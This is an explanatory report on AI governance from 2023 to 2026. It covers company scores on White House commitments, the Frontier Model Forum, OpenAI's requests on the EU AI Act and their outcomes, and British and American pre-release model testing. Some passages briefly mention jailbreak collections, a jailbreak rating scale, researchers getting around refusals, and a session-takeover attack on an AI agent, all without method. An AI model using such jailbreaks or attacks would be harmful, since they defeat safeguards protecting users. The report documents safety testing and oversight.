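The White House set up no system to check whether companies kept their commitments. The most thorough attempt to do so is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats and whether it reports its models' limitations. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every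 indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13.

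Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but 17 fits its details better. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored two out of three points, and the other two can have scored only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48. Meta, which deliberately publishes the weights of many of its models, was among the eleven that scored zero.

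The highest score, 92 percent for marking AI content, is misleading because many companies got full credit when they made no sound or images to mark. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent, still the highest for any promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

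A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish, and a lab has good reasons not to describe its defenses against spies in detail. Some of the eleven probably protect their weights much better than their scores imply. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

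Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent. The gap doesn't show that membership improved anyone's conduct. The promises best describe the members' products, while Palantir and Salesforce mostly build on other companies' models. Forum members also employ more people to write safety frameworks and model reports, which are the documents the researchers read. Part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because companies got one of the 30 points largely for belonging to the Forum.

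The scores also don't measure what the promises changed. A company gets the same point for continuing an old practice as for starting a new one, and OpenAI, for example, was publishing reports on its models' risks before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories to any future commitments publish a report within six months on what they did to meet each one, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

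### The Forum in 2026 and a proposed successor

In 2026 the Forum has mostly written technical guidance and passed warnings between its members. It published six short briefs from January through July, on subjects such as security for AI agents and how to report incidents (Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*). In March it answered a government request for information about agents. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee on June 4 and argued for "trusted and credible channels" for passing information from industry to policymakers and the public (Meserole (2026)).

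The Forum's private channel for sharing information has so far served the companies more than the governments that asked for it. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous new abilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged material such as collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The Forum planned to invite other AI companies next and to set up channels to governments "as needed", although its founding announcement had promised those channels in 2023.

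The Forum's latest product is a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the scale scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use and to find. The Forum is still checking whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and is taking public comments until December 21. If the scale works, a lab and an agency could use it to agree on which flaw to fix first, which would give them some of the common language Makanju said was missing.

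Three of the Forum's founders now want a stronger body. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organization (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, drawing on The Information, reports that the organization is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is planned to start in late 2026 or early 2027. It would set rules for reporting incidents, decide who is qualified to audit a lab, and define how the labs' voluntary commitments should work in practice.

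The comparison with FINRA is limited because American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs first wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved. Officials had made much the same request in 2023. The administration has its own voluntary framework under a June 2026 executive order, and the same three labs commented on a draft of it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

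Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to set up an AI safety organization has drawn doubts. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese account of a report by The Information, cites a person who had worked with the Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organization to respond to public concern without solving the problem. The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and some people in the industry fear that those developers would later have to meet standards they had little part in writing.

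## OpenAI's requests on the EU AI Act and what became of them

OpenAI started commenting on European AI law in June 2022, thirteen months before it made its voluntary commitments at the White House. The European law would be binding, and journalists could request the European Commission's records, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI asked for with what legislators did.

### Four levels of risk and a model with no fixed use

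The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, based on how much harm a use of AI could do. The law bans a few uses, such as social scoring (rating people by their behavior). High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, are legal, but the provider has to assess the system before selling it, document how it works and let people oversee it. At the next level, companies mainly have to be open about what they are doing, for example by telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The law puts almost no duties on companies for most other AI, such as spam filters.

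These levels suit a program with one purpose. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could write a joke, sort résumés or draft an exam, and the 2021 proposal had no rule for a system with so many uses. In May 2022 France proposed bringing general-purpose AI into the law, according to BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by business groups. France was then chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws.

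### What OpenAI told officials

A month later, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through freedom of information requests for the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The official who wrote the record noted that OpenAI was worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the visitors described their efforts to reduce risks but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

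OpenAI set out its requests on the EU AI Act in September 2022, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. Its main request concerned an exemption in the French draft. Under that draft, a provider of a general-purpose system would be exempt from the high-risk rules if its instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to think that people might misuse the system anyway.

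OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not studying how their models might be misused. For example, a company that forbade customers to screen job applicants with its model could lose its exemption if its staff reported on how customers might do so anyway, while a rival that never studied the question would keep its exemption. OpenAI proposed instead to exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. OpenAI believed it already met these conditions.

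The paper also addressed an April 2022 draft report for two European Parliament committees, which proposed adding systems to the high-risk list if they produced text that could pass for a person's, or convincing fake audio or video of real people. OpenAI said this could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E high-risk by nature. It suggested relying instead on the Act's requirement that companies disclose AI-generated content.

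OpenAI also wanted an exemption for safety updates that were unlikely to harm anyone. Under the draft, a provider that substantially modified a high-risk system had to have it assessed again, and OpenAI feared that this would delay safety fixes. It gave the example of a hate speech filter, which needs frequent changes as new slurs and social movements appear. It proposed that if harm became likely, the provider should undo the change and go through a new assessment. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the assessments might not apply to it at all because it mostly supplied general-purpose systems, so it was partly arguing for its customers.

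Finally, OpenAI asked for a narrower list of high-risk uses in education and employment. One of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and the draft's phrase "advertising vacancies" might have covered that. OpenAI also wanted to keep teachers' use of AI to draft exam questions off the list. It agreed that a system that decides whom to hire should be high-risk.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let legislators make them the legal minimum. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI's proposed exemption would have turned some of those measures into legal conditions. But the company would have decided for itself which steps were reasonable, without the protection of an assessment before release, which the high-risk rules offered.

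OpenAI met the Commission again on March 31, 2023, the day Italy's data protection authority announced its order against ChatGPT. It demonstrated the chatbot's safety features and said that releasing models and adjusting them afterward, or "learning by operating", was very important. Its staff said that instructions could make the system refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had already got around such refusals. Jack Clark of Anthropic had demonstrated this weakness to members of Congress.

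### What Parliament and the final Act did with each request

The text that Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 was its position for negotiations with the Council, though Perrigo called it the final text. According to europeansources.info, the negotiators reached an informal agreement that December, and the Act appeared in the EU's official journal on July 12, 2024.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
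|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from the high-risk rules if the provider excludes such uses and works to prevent misuse | No automatic high-risk label, but separate duties for foundation models | No automatic high-risk label, but duties for all general-purpose models and more for the most powerful |
| Drop the amendment on human-looking text and realistic fakes | Amendment gone | No such entry on the high-risk list, but a duty to label AI content |
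| Allow safety updates without a new assessment | Exemption only for changes planned in the first assessment | Much the same, with no exemption for safety updates as such |
| Leave out low-risk uses in education and employment | Listed uses count as high-risk only if they pose a significant risk | Exemption for uses that don't materially influence decisions, but never for profiling people |

OpenAI did best on the second and fourth requests. The recruitment entry in the final list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers "targeted job advertisements" instead of advertising vacancies in general. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out the exemption, which applies, for example, to a system that does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for someone else's assessment.

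The European Commission's examples are very close to OpenAI's. In education, the Commission exempts a tool that suggests questions a teacher can use to judge whether a student is ready for a course. Its employment examples exclude software that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording from the high-risk category, but include software that chooses which social media users see an advertisement.

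A provider that uses the exemption must document why it considers its system not high-risk and register the system in an EU database. The Commission tried to drop the registration requirement in its recent changes to the Act but failed, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* (2026).

OpenAI got little of what it wanted on safety updates. The final text's definition of a substantial modification, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces, excludes changes that the provider planned in its first assessment, which could include regular updates to a hate speech filter. An urgent fix for an unforeseen flaw would need a new assessment if it affected compliance, even if it made the system safer. The 2021 proposal already had a similar exemption for systems that keep learning after release, so OpenAI can take little credit for the one in the final text.

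OpenAI's main request had mixed results. In December 2022, three months after OpenAI sent its paper, the Council adopted a text that still withheld the exemption from providers with reason to expect misuse. Parliament then wrote separate duties for what it called foundation models, including assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing copyrighted training material. These were lighter than the high-risk rules, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category, though the drafts it commented on in 2022 had contained no such duties.

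Part of the clause that OpenAI wanted to delete may also return. In 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* explains that a provider could not rely on disclaimers if people were realistically going to use its system for high-risk purposes. OpenAI's proposed exemption began with a disclaimer of this kind.

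### Whether OpenAI's requests caused the changes

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, read the white paper for Perrigo and said, "They got what they asked for." Her description fits the amendment on human-looking content, which disappeared, and the education and employment uses, where Leufer thought the new exemption very much met OpenAI's wishes. It fits the safety updates poorly. Even where OpenAI got what it wanted, that doesn't show that its paper was the reason.

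Google and Microsoft, both larger companies with far bigger offices in Brussels, had made the same general case, telling officials that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general models. Officials would have heard the argument even if OpenAI had written nothing.

The American government made the same argument in October 2022, when it sent the EU an informal comment on the Council's draft, the *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). It said that requiring all providers of general-purpose AI to follow the risk rules would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). In August, Brookings (2022), which is outside the industry, had also criticized the Council's plan,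 calling one of the changes unusual and harmful.

Legislators could also see the merit of some of the requests for themselves. The rules on disclosing AI content overlapped with the amendment on human-looking text, and few people think polishing a job description is as dangerous as choosing whom to hire. By December 2022 the Council had its own version of that exemption, for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. OpenAI's proposed wording doesn't appear in the final Act. The documents Perrigo published contain neither a negotiator's note citing the paper nor a draft that changed soon after a meeting in the way OpenAI had proposed, either of which would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's influence.

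In response to the story, OpenAI said it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers in the E.U.", to explain how it released systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft. Officials do ask companies for such comments, and the request also matters for the EU's lobbying register, which excludes replies to direct requests for facts or expertise. An account of how OpenAI monitored its customers would fall under that exception, but replacement wording for articles of the Act is much harder to describe as factual information, even if officials asked for it.

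The paper is consistent with Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, since the license he proposed there would not have covered the models OpenAI was already selling. But an official who had read only the testimony would probably have expected OpenAI to be easier to regulate than it appears to be from the Commission's records.

### Altman's threat to leave Europe

On May 24, 2023, during his foreign tour, Altman said publicly in London that he had many criticisms of the Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He was worried that the law would treat ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, accused him of attempting blackmail. On May 26, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

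The threat probably had little effect on the law. Parliament's committees had approved the duties for foundation models on May 11, and the full Parliament adopted them three weeks after Altman spoke. The threat was also hard to believe, because leaving would have meant giving up a market of about 450 million people. But Altman showed European governments how much they depended on an American company, and some had begun to support domestic companies.

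### France, Germany and Italy defend their own companies

The Council and Parliament had to agree by about the end of 2023 to finish the law before the European elections in June 2024. By autumn they were discussing a compromise that would apply some rules to all foundation models and more to the most powerful ones. On November 10, a technical meeting ended early because France, Germany and Italy would not accept any binding rules on the models.

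The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper later that month. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI. Developers of foundation models would follow mandatory codes of conduct and publish information about what each model could do, but would face no penalties at first.

France had changed sides since 2022, when its officials proposed bringing general-purpose AI into the Act, though a country chairing the Council is supposed to look for compromises and may write texts it doesn't much like. In the meantime, three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023.

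Mistral had close ties to the French state. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, took part in its first funding round of €105 million. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and said publicly that the Act could kill the company. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both sat on the committee the French government set up in September 2023 to advise it on generative AI. OpenAI had put its case to officials in Brussels through a meeting and a white paper, while Mistral's people were already advising one of the governments that would vote on the law.

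Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company, had a similar position in Germany on a smaller scale. It was building an AI assistant for civil servants in the state of Baden-Württemberg, so the government was both its customer and its regulator. On November 6, 2023, four days before the meeting that broke up, it announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included SAP, Bosch and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl.

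Mensch argued that the Act began as a product safety law and should go back to regulating products. On this view, a model is closer to a programming language than to a medical device, and a small developer can't foresee everything its customers will build. Supporters of Parliament's position answered that the customers are often small companies too. They said a hospital or start-up that buys access to a model can't retrain it or see what went into it, so regulating products instead of models would put the duties on those least able to meet them. Dividing models by how powerful they were would also have spared Mistral the heavier rules at the time.

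The companies' ties don't fully explain what the governments did. Italy joined France and Germany although it had no comparable lab to protect. Many European industrial companies also opposed the rules, and executives from more than 150 of them had signed an open letter against Parliament's text that June. Still, Mistral gave the governments the argument that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American models, which OpenAI could not have made for itself. The governments wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than models, as Google and Microsoft had wanted all along.

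Late on December 8, the negotiators agreed on a version of the two-level compromise:

- Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from the first two duties.
- Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

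Outside estimates suggest GPT-4 had used about twice that amount of computing power. Mistral's models were well below it then, although outsiders think one released in July 2024 exceeded it. The three governments lost the argument over binding duties, but the law kept a version of their codes of conduct. A company can follow a code of practice to show that it is meeting its duties, and the Commission can still fine it if it isn't.

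The idea of protecting European companies from American ones soon looked weaker. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in it. The deal angered members of Parliament who had heard for months that Mistral was Europe's independent alternative. Later that year Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the leading models and turned to helping companies and governments use AI.

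### The code of practice and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, the safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models.

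Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) noted that companies outside the code could expect stricter checks. These companies must meet the same legal duties and find their own way to prove that they do.

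Signing the code probably required little extra work from labs that already tested their models and published the results. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a post from its global affairs department, says the company contributed to and endorsed the code, and describes how its existing safety framework fits the requirements. OpenAI still asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based", but its legal position has changed. In 2022 it cited its own safeguards to argue that GPT-3 should not be classed as high-risk, and it now has to show the Commission that its safeguards work.

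The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine model providers until a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On August 29, 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

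The Office started this work under pressure from both sides. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had been silent about the breach at Hugging Face in July. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had joined researchers and campaigners in urging the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

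### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to most uses on the list, including hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament passed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

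The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the high-risk rules to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to assess systems, which had made compliance harder than expected. Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, Mistral among them, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models. They got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses but none for the models. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily and that the changes are more cosmetic than real, because they bought time without fixing the rules.

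The rules for the high-risk category, which OpenAI worked to stay out of in 2022, won't apply to anyone before the end of 2027, while the Commission can already enforce the duties that legislators wrote for models like OpenAI's. The high-risk rules would have been the heavier burden, and OpenAI will still be better off outside them when they take effect. For now, its customers gain more from the delay than it does, since a company that uses GPT models to rank job applicants has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it.

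From December 2, 2026, the 2026 law also bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. For a general image generator, the ban depends partly on whether the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent such images. OpenAI's white paper had suggested a similar test, proposing to exempt providers that looked for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The legislators used the idea to decide when a company is breaking the law, and they expect the measures to match the state of the art.

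## Britain's early access to models and the Bletchley summit

While the EU debated duties for model makers in 2023, the British government put off writing a broad AI law. It wanted to assess the labs' models independently, so it hired researchers and asked the labs for access.

On May 24, the day Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU, he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The chief executives agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding.

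Sunak (2023) announced in his June 12 *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three labs had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Early access would let officials test a model before its public release, while priority access could mean little more than a fast connection to a product already on sale. A week later, The Next Web reported in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share. The promise required little of the labs at that stage, and it earned them the goodwill of a government that wanted to host global AI regulation.

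### A research team inside a ministry

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that month. The government had modeled it on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

The taskforce belonged to a department with roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hardly anyone in the department could check an explanation of OpenAI's models that spring, when the company itself had hardly any staff to explain them to officials. The renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) quoted Eric Schmidt's remark that "there's no one in the government who could get it right" in its first progress report, and set out to disprove it.

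Hogarth measured the team's progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 in June 2023, 50 in early September, 150 at the end of October and 168 the following January. This measure is crude because it rises as people stay in the job. The number of staff is a better guide to how many models the team could test. In February 2024 the team had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*).

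The Frontier AI Taskforce found recruiting hard because the labs paid far more. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in its second report. Several recruits came from the labs anyway. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving had run a safety team at Google DeepMind after working at OpenAI. One of the taskforce's partners, ARC Evals, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

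OpenAI was soon hiring former officials while Britain hired former OpenAI staff, and moves in either direction can divide loyalties. A researcher from a lab may share its view of which risks matter, or hope to go back. But that researcher also knows where the lab's tests are weak, which the ministry did not. The taskforce applied the civil service's normal rules on conflicts of interest and jobs after leaving government. Leung, at least, stayed, and by the end of 2025 was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the testing body's chief technology officer, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

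### Six companies write down their safety policies

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before the summit Sunak had announced. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on October 27, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which dangers to watch for and at what level it would slow or pause development.

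The government published its own list of 42 good practices the same day, and stressed that companies did not have to follow it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the companies' policies with this list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen researchers gave each company 0, 1 or 2 points for each practice, for a maximum of 84.

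| Company | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | Short answers, no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Protecting model weights and preventing misuse |

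Anthropic was the only company that had already published a scaling policy. It lost points on training data partly because it seemed to think the question was about users' data, so the scores depend on both what each company did and how well its staff answered. None of the six scored well on sharing information with governments, although in June three had promised Sunak access to their models.

A minister got six companies to answer the same questions in public within about two months, without a law requiring it. Outsiders could compare the answers and see which companies had no plan yet for stopping.

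### Who was at Bletchley

The UK government counted about 150 representatives at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Half of the 40 industry organizations on the guest list had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). On the first day, the taskforce's researchers demonstrated risks such as misuse and loss of human control. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of AI.

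Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the American and British trade union federations, objected to it in an open letter (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). They called the summit a "closed door event" that left out the workers and communities AI affected most. They also thought it focused on remote dangers while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms.

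The first complaint is only partly fair. The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which study the harms the letter described. But far fewer such groups took part in the main talks. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Kak praised the promise of testing but warned that governments risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Medium-sized technology companies also complained that they had no way to take part.

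Later events gave more support to the second complaint. The taskforce hired Rumman Chowdhury in October to work on the social effects of AI, but by February Chowdhury was no longer a research director there. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took over that work. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias.

### What the testing agreement committed anyone to

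On the second day Sunak announced what he called a "landmark" agreement on testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement of the agreement, lists only ten countries, not including China, and the EU, although Axios described the agreement as one among 27 governments. The companies listed are the seven that had made commitments at the White House in July, plus Mistral and xAI.

The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release. They did not specify which models would be tested, how early, or what would happen if a model failed. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's permanent successor, to do the testing.

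The statement gives governments a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", wording that mattered more later than it did at the time. Nearly all the leading models were American, so it gave the United States a stronger claim to test them than Britain had. Britain could rely only on a looser passage about governments protecting their citizens from models used in their countries, and on the companies' goodwill.

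### What a lab does when it gives access

A lab and a government have to settle several questions about access to models, and the lab's policy staff can answer few of them alone. Officials and journalists often talk about access more simply, as something a lab either gives or doesn't.

1. **Which version.** Testers who want to know the worst a model could do need one that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, often called a helpful-only version. Testers who want to know whether the safeguards work need the version the public will get. Engineers have to set up either one separately and keep it secure, because an unreleased model is valuable to thieves.
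2. **How early.** The sooner testing starts, the more time the lab has to fix what the testers find, but the less the tested model resembles the final one.
3. **What testers may see.** They might see only the model's answers, or also its written reasoning and the signals from the systems that monitor it. Lawyers care about this because such details may be trade secrets.
4. **What happens to the findings.** The lab's engineers have to reproduce each flaw and fix it, usually in the busiest weeks before a launch.
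5. **Who may publish.** Both sides want to keep instructions for weapons or hacking out of print, and the lab also wants to protect its secrets and its launch.

The second question is the hardest. Suppose a lab finishes training a model six weeks before release and keeps adjusting its safeguards until the last week, and that thorough testing takes three weeks. If testers start after one week, they finish with two weeks left for repairs, but the lab will have changed the safeguards they tested by the time it releases the model. If they wait for the final version, the lab has to release the model before they finish or delay its launch. Neither Sunak's promise nor the Bletchley statement set a minimum period.

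In 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute deep access to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can act on websites for its user. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, the testers had helpful-only versions and could read the reasoning of the system that monitored the models for safety. They found more than a dozen weaknesses, many of which someone with an ordinary account would probably have missed, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained some of its filters in response.

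The British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They gave Anthropic their findings before the model's October release and published results in November. Only the American results on biology appeared, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

### Late access and missing access

Four months after Sunak's speech, the taskforce wrote that it was still "working in collaboration" with the companies to secure the access they had promised. In February 2024, Hogarth announced that the institute had begun testing models before release, but didn't name the models or the companies.

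That month the Financial Times reported friction between the institute and the companies. According to China Daily's account of the report, people close to the companies said the firms had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the institute's tests, and that they wanted the institute to work faster. Hogarth replied on LinkedIn that companies had agreed to tests before release and the institute was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson also said testing was under way.

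These claims can all be true. "Leading AI companies" could mean two of the nine at Bletchley, and the institute could receive a model so close to launch that the tests changed nothing. The companies also had a point about speed, because the institute had only 23 technical researchers to test for misuse, effects on society, the ability to act independently and the strength of safeguards, an average of fewer than six per subject. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, where it could hire more easily and work close to the labs.

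Outsiders can rarely check which labs have given the government access to their models, because it won't say. In a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to say which companies had shared their latest models, citing commercial and security reasons. That discretion probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also lets a lab withhold a model without outsiders noticing.

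In one case that became public, Google DeepMind, one of the three labs in Sunak's 2023 announcement, did not give the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release in March 2025, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, which relays TIME's reporting from August 2025. The 60 British parliamentarians wanted Google to name its outside testers, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The definition mattered because Google had first offered the model as an experimental version, and a company that doesn't count such a version as a release can let millions of people use a model before its promises apply. Google DeepMind gave the institute access to the model's successor, Gemini 3, before release.

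By November 2024 the British government seemed to be leaning away from compulsory testing, according to Hersey (2024) in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*.

### The American testing body

Vice President Harris used the Bletchley summit to promote an American AI Safety Institute. The administration placed it in NIST, the standards agency whose funding Jack Clark had been lobbying for. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. The agreements were voluntary, but they at least give officials a document to point to when a lab is slow to provide access.

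The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its technical work continued, and its testers then found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, could let an attacker take over a user's session. According to Burges Salmon, their attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

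In 2026 CAISI took part in the government's June talks with Anthropic, and labs were still sharing models voluntarily. The three main bills before Congress that December would give legal power over models to a regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already sits, while Britain's institute had no comparable prospect of gaining such power.

### Seventeen days without new American models

Britain's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organizations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

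On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without first giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had done so, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared that Washington would become the only tester, Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

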